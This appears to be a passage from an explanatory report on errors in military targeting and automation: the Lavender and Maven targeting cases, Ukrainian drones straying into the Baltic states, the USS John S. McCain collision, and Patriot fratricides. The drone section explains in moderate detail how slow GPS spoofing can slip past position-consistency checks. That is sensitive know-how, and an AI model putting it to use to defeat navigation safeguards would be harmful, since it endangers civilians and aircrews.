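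| Targets on the list | If checks catch 90% of wrong entries | If checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 13,000 | 13 | 65 |

With the better checks, 99.9% of strikes hit what the planners meant to hit, which a commander could sincerely call precise. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is still about 10% for 100 targets and 63% for 1,000. The error rate also doesn't measure the harm from a wrong strike, which may destroy an empty warehouse or a school full of people.

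A longer list could also weaken the checks. Twenty reviewers working ten hours each can spend two hours on each of 100 targets, but only 12 minutes on each of 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time military operators have for this review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

The quality of the entries may also fall, because planners are likely to use the best-documented targets first. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If commanders keep requesting targets at that stage, analysts may have to propose sites they know less about.

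More strikes could still reduce total harm if they ended a war sooner, but that has not happened in the war with Iran. Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began, and Feldstein said leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

### Lavender, a list of people

Armies also make lists of people, whose roles are harder to establish than the use of a building. *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of armed groups and then searched for similar people. The officers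 said that, at its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people.

According to Abraham, the army approved wide use of the system about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

If the error rate was 10% across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. With a sample of 300 names, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. These figures don't measure wrongful deaths, because some of those people may never have been attacked, and strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on the list.

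Because militants are a small share of the population, a list can be wrong about one name in ten even if the software rarely misjudges anyone. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000 would amount to less than 0.2% of those who were not militants. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Some officers told Abraham that the software could mark police and civil-defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. A reviewer with a broad definition of membership might have counted some of them as militants.

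The short reviews would have corrected few errors, because confirming that someone is male removes women from the list but not men whom the software has wrongly identified as militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, so thorough review would have required far more staff or a much shorter list.

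The Israeli army denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about names, since officers could treat a ranked database as a target list whatever the army calls it. But the 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews rest on anonymous testimony, and no outsider has examined the sample. If the testimony is accurate, Lavender's machine learning made errors and people decided to accept them.

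### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, looked for the effect of AI in data from a whole campaign. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when the American military introduced Project Maven's image recognition there, with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

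| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

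The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the new rules for using force. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The two years before Maven therefore include about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones.

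Amnesty International's separate counts suggest that the rules mattered more than Maven at first. The United States carried out 14 strikes in 2016, or slightly more than one a month, according to the Mail & Guardian. SpaceWar reports 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, almost four a month, with the surge beginning in April, eight months before Maven arrived. In 2018, the first full year with Maven, there were at least 47, still about four a month. The rate then jumped to 12 a month in early 2019. AI might have contributed to that later increase, but so might other changes in the war.

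Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm in Somalia. This is a fair reading of the data, but a benefit would be hard to detect with this study design. If the software had prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused many more, the totals could look the same. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

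Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria that suggests one way AI could lead to additional harm. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account was true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle but people misjudged who was inside, a judgement they might never have had to make without the detection.

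Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after an operation. To measure the effect of AI, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used it and compare them with strikes that did not, in the same place and months and under the same rules. Investigators would then need to establish who died in each strike, including those the military had recorded as successes.

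## Drone and ship navigation

The missiles that hit the school at Minab reached the coordinates their planners had chosen. A drone can have the right coordinates for its target and still end up somewhere else if its estimate of its own position is wrong. In 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian oil ports repeatedly strayed into the Baltic states. Reports of these flights mention no deaths there, but the drones that strayed on one night contributed to the fall of a government.

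### How a drone works out where it is

Satellite navigation measures distance by time. Each satellite, about 20,000 km above the Earth, broadcasts its position and the exact time, and the drone's receiver calculates

distance to the satellite = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)

A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 m, and the clock in a small receiver isn't that accurate. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites, enough to solve for its three coordinates and its own clock error. Under an open sky, the calculated position is usually accurate to within several metres. The signals are very faint when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center, quoted in C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), called such interference "unfortunately,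 very easy".

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get distance. Nobody can jam this process, but the computer adds up the sensors' errors too. Suppose an accelerometer always reads 0.001 g too high, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). After ten minutes,

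position error = ½ × 0.00981 m/s² × (600 s)² ≈ 1,800 m

After five minutes the error is about 440 m, because it grows with the square of the time. The calculation assumes a constant bias along one horizontal line, a perfect starting position and no corrections. It also leaves out a feedback effect in which the computer's estimate of the direction of gravity drifts along with its estimate of position, partly cancelling the bias. Over ten minutes this only lowers the error to about 1.7 km, but over several hours the effect is so large that the formula no longer applies.

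Errors in direction grow with distance. If a drone flies 1,000 km on a heading that is wrong by one degree,

sideways error = 1,000 km × sin 1° ≈ 17 km

This calculation treats the Earth as flat and the route as a single straight line, with a constant error, no wind and no in-flight correction. On a real flight with many turns, some of the errors would cancel out. The distance is realistic, though. Military Times reports that some of Ukraine's targets near the Baltic Sea were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, and that such long flights can magnify small navigational errors.

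A drone can correct this drift by comparing the ground with a stored map. In terrain matching, it measures the height of the ground along its path and searches the map for the same sequence of hills and valleys. In image matching, it compares camera pictures with satellite photographs. In both methods, the software scores many possible positions and picks the one that matches best.

The wrong place can get the best match score. For example, a drone might be flying over a snowy field with one straight road. Its true position scores 0.81 because a farmer has built a barn since the satellite photograph was taken, while a similar field 6 km to the east scores 0.83. The software picks the other field and moves a fairly good inertial position estimate 6 km east. It could reject matches when the top two scores are this close, but over uniform ground it would then reject nearly every match and get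 almost no corrections.

The map-matching method proposed in *SASGeo* (2026) may find too few features to fix a position over forests, deserts, snow fields or open water. Snow also causes trouble for methods that estimate movement by tracking features from one camera image to the next. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested three such methods on a ground robot and found that flat, featureless snow was the main source of drift for all of them. Ploughed roads and the tracks of earlier vehicles helped because they gave the cameras features to track.

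Strike drones fly low to avoid radar, which makes it harder to match their camera images to satellite images. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), the winning team's paper on a European contest without satellite navigation, reports that only three of nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Some teams tried image matching, which proved highly unreliable at such low altitudes. Military drones may carry better sensors than the contestants had, but the contest suggests that a camera is not a simple replacement for GPS.

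### Why spoofing is harder to notice than jamming

A jammed receiver stops producing a position, so software can easily detect the failure and switch to inertial navigation at once. A spoofed receiver locks on to the stronger false signal and keeps producing positions, which may look normal.

The way software combines its estimates can make this worse. A common method gives each source a weight according to its expected error:

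weight of the satellite position = *I*² / (*I*² + *S*²)

Here *I* is the typical error of the inertial estimate and *S* is that of the satellite position. If *I* is 1,000 m and *S* is 10 m, the satellite position gets 99.99% of the weight. This is the right choice when the signal is genuine, but when it is false, the drone almost entirely ignores the only estimate that the enemy can't interfere with.

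Designers therefore add a check, such as rejecting any satellite position more than 3 km from the inertial one. This stops a crude attack that moves the position 50 km in a second. But an attacker who shifts it by 5 m every second can move it 3 km in ten minutes without triggering the check, because the software uses each accepted position to correct the inertial estimate, which keeps the two close together. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) confirms that spoofing which imitates natural drift can escape threshold-based checks.

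Such an attack is difficult to carry out. *Drones in Distress* (2019) explains that a covert spoofer must track the target accurately and match the false signal's power and frequency to it, and may only be able to change the target's position by limited amounts. An overt spoofer can impose any position but risks detection.

A spoofed drone turns away from the false position. If a drone flying north on its planned line receives a position 50 km east of that line, it will fly 50 km west to get back. *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (BB.LV, 2026) reports that experts gave The Telegraph this explanation for some of the Baltic incursions. They suggested that a drone with a false position deep inside Russia would head west towards NATO territory. Ramsey Faragher, a navigation specialist, added that false signals can corrupt the drone's clock. If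 the date jumps by ten years, the computer may restart or lose control in flight.

C4ISRNET reports that newer Ukrainian long-range drones have antennas that filter out spoofed signals, with cameras and inertial sensors as backups. Satellites can also add a cryptographic signature to their messages, which makes forgery harder but does not protect against jamming.

### What a drone does when its position is uncertain

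A drone that loses its radio link can still follow a stored route if it can determine its position. Losing its position is more serious, because it can then no longer follow the route. A long-range attack drone may have no pilot who can intervene, so its designers have to decide before launch how it will respond to that loss.

| Response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Continue on inertial navigation | The error grows, and the drone may cross a border or hit the wrong building |
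| Return to base | The drone needs the very position it has lost, and may bring a live warhead back to its own side |
| Circle and wait for the signal | Wind carries the drone away, and it may run out of fuel over a town |
| Crash deliberately | The software may not know what is below, and the warhead may explode |
| Disarm the warhead | The falling drone can still do damage, and a false alarm wastes the attack |

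Disarming looks safest for bystanders, but spoofing can defeat a simple rule. Suppose a drone disarms whenever it leaves Russian airspace. If it is over Latvia and a false signal places it 50 km further east, the software calculates that it is still over Russia and leaves the warhead armed. Disarming the drone whenever its sensor readings conflict for long would work better, but an enemy who learned of that rule could protect a port by jamming the area around it. The attacker therefore has a military reason to let the drone continue, and the neighbouring country bears much of the risk.

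Ukraine has not explained how its drones respond. Some that strayed came down with live explosives, so any safeguards on them either failed or were never triggered.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Ukraine's main targets in the region were Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland. According to a Reuters analysis carried by NDTV, Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40% of its oil and gas exports. The route from Ukraine runs along the borders of several NATO members, and stray drones had already reached the Baltic states in 2025.

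The incursions became a serious problem in March 2026. Military Times describes three within about 48 hours. On the night of 23 March, a Ukrainian drone crashed in the Varėna district of Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Early on 25 March, another exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 that morning, a third struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. The commander of Estonia's forces was fairly confident that it carried explosives. Nobody was hurt and the station's output did not change, but the government held an emergency session. A nationwide alarm caused confusion because it did not name the affected region.

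On 7 May, several drones entered Latvia from Russia. European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026) reports two hits on an oil depot in the city of Rēzekne, while bne IntelliNews' *Latvian PM Silina resigns as coalition collapses amid political infighting* reports one. The depot's fuel tanks were empty. Latvia's defences missed the drone, and residents received phone alerts about an hour after the impact, according to bne IntelliNews' *Latvian defence minister resigns after drone crash*.

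Three days later the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, announced his resignation, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (2026), but *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Evika Siliņa sacked him. His party, the Progressives, then left the coalition, which had held only 52 of the 100 seats in parliament, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May. She blamed "political jealousy and narrow party interests". An election was five months away and the majority was thin, so the navigation error, which had damaged some empty tanks, was probably the trigger for the government's collapse and not its only cause.

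Hallam reports that the next drone to reach Estonia crossed the border from Russia at about noon on 19 May, during heavy jamming and spoofing. A Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot it down with a single missile at 12:14. NATO told Reuters that this was the first time its air-policing mission had fired a missile in defence of the alliance since the Baltic states joined in 2004. Ukraine apologised. A day later, an alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters, closed the airport and cleared parliament.

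The flights continued through the summer. On 8 June a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia, according to United24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace*. On 18 October another crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that the drone had crossed several districts, and that officials delayed the alerts while the military checked whether the threat was real.

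On the night of 10–11 November, during a large attack on Ust-Luga, four drones set off alerts in all three Baltic countries. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) traces one that apparently entered Lithuania from Belarus, may have flown briefly into Poland, then went north past Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and one of their missiles landed near the town of Biržai, according to Digi24's *Drone care vizau un port petrolier din Rusia au pus în alertă*. The danger to residents had ruled out firing over the outskirts of Kaunas. On 27 November, Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reported new alerts in Latvia and Estonia. Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without establishing where the intruder came from.

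Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, reported that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 separate days by the end of November (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). Most stayed for only minutes. Six came down in Estonia, including the one the F-16 destroyed. Herem compared this with the thousands of drones that had attacked nearby Russian targets. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% crossed the border. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

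### Did Russia steer the drones or only jam them?

Ukraine accuses Russia of diverting the drones on purpose. Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, told Reuters that the country had intelligence to prove this, but Ukraine has not published it. Lithuania's foreign minister also called the diversions deliberate. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in the region in May, up from three at the start of 2025.

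Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace. In May its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was preparing launches from Latvia and warned of "just retribution". The service offered no evidence, according to an Associated Press overview carried by KURV. The Baltic states and Ukraine reject the accusation, and Herem found no reason to doubt that the drones entered by accident.

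Several observers accept that Russia interferes with the drones but doubt that it chooses where they go. KAS's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and suggests that disruption usually just causes navigation errors. TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* reports that after a stray drone reached the country in August 2025, Estonia's military intelligence chief said Russia was jamming signals to protect its own strategic sites.

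The two explanations are hard to separate because a spoofer who only wants to protect a port can produce the same flight path. If the transmitter sends every drone in range the same false position to the east, all of them will turn west, and some will cross into Latvia even though nobody aimed them there. A similar accident happened in reverse in September 2026. NATO jets shot down an armed Russian drone over Lithuania, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). The Lithuanian president said in the same report that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently pushed it off course, and nobody suggests that Ukraine was trying to attack Lithuania.

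Geography also weakens one popular version of the accusation, which places the transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve limits the reach of a transmitter on the ground:

range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height), with heights in metres

A signal from a 50-metre mast reaches an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from about 440 km away, close to the 450 km range that Lithuania gives for the transmitters. It reaches a drone flying at 100 metres from only about 70 km away. Kaliningrad is therefore an unlikely source of interference with low-flying drones over eastern Latvia or Estonia, though transmitters near the ports or along Russia's border could easily affect these drones.

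Some drones may have strayed without being spoofed. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border, knowing that Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If a planned route passed 10 km from the border, a heading error of one degree over 800 km would move the drone about 14 km sideways, enough to cross. Herem lists human error, faults in the drone's settings, and both electronic and conventional air defence as possible causes.

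Small errors can't explain every flight. The November drone, for example, entered Lithuania well west of a direct route from Ukraine to Ust-Luga. Lithuania's army chief thought it reasonable to blame Russian electronic warfare, but Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation.

On the published evidence, Russian interference probably caused many of the incursions, but there is no proof that Russia picked the destinations. Recordings of the false signals could help show whether it did. A false position that changed to follow individual drones would point to deliberate steering, whereas a fixed one would suggest a crude defence of the area. Russia might also have started the interference to protect its ports and then welcomed the side effects. Keir Giles of the research institute Chatham House told The Telegraph that the interference costs Moscow nothing and that Russia has no reason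 to stop. A government deciding how to respond has to judge intent from a flight path that fits all of these explanations.

### Was there AI on board?

None of these accounts identifies a machine-learning system on a drone that strayed. Even the type of drone can be uncertain. Finland's air force initially identified a drone that crashed there in March as a Liutyi, a Ukrainian strike drone, because a fighter pilot had mistaken it for one. Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* reports that investigators later identified it as a Chaika decoy.

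The Ukrainian Liutyi drone combines satellite navigation, inertial guidance and terrain matching, and carries a warhead of up to 75 kg, according to DroneXL's *Fourth Ukrainian drone found in Finland* (2026). None of these techniques requires machine learning. For terrain matching, engineers can write rules that compare ground heights with a map. CSIS describes add-on AI modules for navigation and target recognition that fit Ukrainian drones of many sizes, including long-range ones, but nobody has publicly linked such a module to a stray drone.

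The incursions are therefore best classified as failures of ordinary automation under enemy interference, though some may also have involved human planning errors. More AI might have prevented some of them, because a drone that recognised the Latvian countryside could have detected that its satellite position was false. But such a drone might also have matched the terrain to the wrong place with high confidence.

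### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

A vessel can also go off course when its position is known and its steering works. On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

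The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the engines from a single touch-screen station. To reduce the helmsman's workload, the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the engines at the neighbouring station. During the change, someone on the bridge accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman's controls no longer had any effect, and the crew concluded that the steering had failed, although the rudder would have responded to the other station the whole time.

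While the crew tried to regain control, the left and right engines were at different settings, which pushed the ship to one side. A brief rudder command from an emergency steering position added to the turn, and the destroyer swung left into the tanker's path. A separate investigation, reported in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, found that the ships collided within three minutes of the turn. At its speed of 18 knots, the destroyer would cover about 1.7 km in that time. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, and the NTSB put the damage to the ship at more than $100 million.

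The steering system was running in a backup manual mode that removed its safeguard against accidental transfers. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that the captain had become used to this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. Operators from other crews told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read.

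The screen also hid information that older equipment would have shown. A sailor can see and feel the position of a mechanical throttle, and can tell at a glance that the engines are set differently if two levers are at different angles. The NTSB concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", as quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*.

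The NTSB still named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls, and the bridge crew was badly short of sleep. The collision resulted from failures of people and ordinary automation, and involved no machine learning. Better training would have helped, but the software made it easy for the crew to make a dangerous mistake without recognising it.

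The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. It later surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in August 2019 it announced plans to start fitting them to its destroyers the following summer. *Machine Failing* notes that the Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on designing equipment for human users. The paper found no evidence that sailors would have a say in the new design either.

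## Air and missile defence

An air-defence crew may have less than one minute to decide whether a mark on a screen is an incoming missile or a returning friendly aircraft, compared with the up to three minutes that sailors on the John S. McCain had between the sudden turn and the collision. Computers therefore do most of the analysis, and the crew may see little more than the result.

### From radar echo to launch

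*Evaluation of the Safety Risks* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) splits an air-defence engagement into four stages: sensing, communicating, engaging, and checking whether the interceptor destroyed the target. Most of the mistakes in the cases below happened before launch, so it helps to divide that part of the engagement more finely.

A hypothetical battery detects a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile, 100 km away. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, so it would arrive in 60 seconds. The crew wants to destroy it while it is still 20 km away, and the interceptor needs 17 seconds to reach that point. That leaves 31 seconds between detection and launch.

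| Step | What happens | Seconds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar pulses bounce off an object | 2 | The object flies too low for the radar to see |
| Track | Repeated echoes give its speed, height and direction | 6 | The radar looks for the next echo in the wrong place |
| Classify | The computer compares the flight path with stored criteria | 1 | A descending jet fits the criteria for a missile |
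| Identify | The battery sends a coded signal and waits for a reply | 2 | A friendly aircraft does not answer |
| Decide | The crew or the computer chooses whether to fire | 20 | Nobody questions the classification |

Slower targets usually allow more time. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on radar 20 km away takes almost seven minutes to arrive. A cruise missile flying 20 metres above flat ground comes into view of a radar on a 10-metre mast at about 31 km, and at 250 metres per second it arrives in about two minutes.

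Identification relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange that shows an aircraft is friendly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder (the radio that replies) may be broken or the air defence battery may lack the right codes.

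A Patriot crew can engage a target in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the computer detects, tracks and classifies objects, but a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer can launch without that decision, and the operator's role is to stop it if something looks wrong. Manual mode is less of a safeguard than it seems if the operator has only the computer's output to go on.

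Either mode can produce two opposite errors. A false positive leads the battery to fire at friendly forces or civilians, as happened with the airliners Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. A false negative lets a missile through. Human review can catch some false positives, but it takes seconds that the battery may need to stop a real missile.

### The clock error at Dhahran

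On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery covering that area was switched on, but its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky for the missile.

After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later and examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echo as irrelevant.

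The prediction depends on the time, which the Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer in effect multiplied it by 0.1. A computer that works in binary can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. GAO blames the computer's 24-bit registers, and its figures match those for a tenth cut off after 23 binary places:

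error per tick = 0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks:

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A third of a second matters because the target, moving at more than 1.5 kilometres per second, travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated the effect for several running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
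|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed. The Patriot loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by half its size, which happens after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for about 100.

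On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office learned from data recorded by Israeli crews that the gate on their Patriots had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down. Engineers finished corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times", but didn't say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to miss a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

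Crews could have used a much simpler remedy: restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew that did this every eight hours would have lost at most four and a half minutes a day, or about 0.3% of the time, and the gate would never have shifted by more than about 55 metres.

The failure involved people and ordinary automation without machine learning. Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at Mach 5. A rule-based program can therefore suffer from something like distribution shift, because its designers also make assumptions about how people will use it.

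### The Tornado and the Hornet

In 2003 the Patriots made the opposite error. The battery that shot down the Tornado on 22 March was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading for it. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The British inquiry identified several contributory factors. The first was the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base in Kuwait. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the weapons Iraq was known to have.

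Other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The missing codes may not have mattered if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the inquiry found that they made such an accident more likely.

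The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio link to another battery. A fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. Waiting a few more seconds might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

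US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found that the crew had followed the rules, and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both sides agree that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. The British account is more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a battery that treats every descending aircraft without a transponder signal as a missile will then make the same mistake.

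Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18C Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review.

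According to a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, the computer recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". A second battery may have seemed to confirm the threat, but batteries running the same classification software can make the same mistake.

Both shootdowns were failures of ordinary automation and the people operating it. Only the crew that shot down the Hornet broke the rules. A person took part in the decision to fire in both cases, but that was not enough to save either aircraft.

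### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriots had performed well against their intended targets. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counts nine interceptions in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reports that crews let six other missiles go because of where the computer predicted they would land. Patriots destroyed eleven targets in these accounts, two of which were friendly aircraft.

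Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. A classifier that recognised every missile but wrongly flagged one sortie in 1,000 would have raised 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so 18% of its alarms (9 out of 50) would have been correct. IFF should remove most of those false alarms, but if it failed on 1% of sorties, it would have left 410 friendly flights unidentified. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

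The real system shot down far fewer than 41 aircraft, but it also had more than 41,000 chances to make a mistake. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and several could observe the same flight. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million observations. A one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown per observation would then produce two or three shootdowns, close to the actual number. The assumption is extreme, but the board also put the number of possible observations in the millions. The problem is even more lopsided for nuclear attack warning systems, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for them to detect.

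A mass missile attack reverses the balance of risks. The table compares the 2003 figures with a hypothetical night when an enemy fires 100 missiles while 400 friendly sorties are in progress. The "quick" setting recognises 99% of missiles and wrongly flags one sortie in 1,000. The "cautious" setting recognises 90% and wrongly flags one in 10,000.

| | Iraq, 2003: false alarms | Iraq, 2003: missed missiles | Mass attack: false alarms | Mass attack: missed missiles |
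|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick setting | 41 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cautious setting | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 10 |

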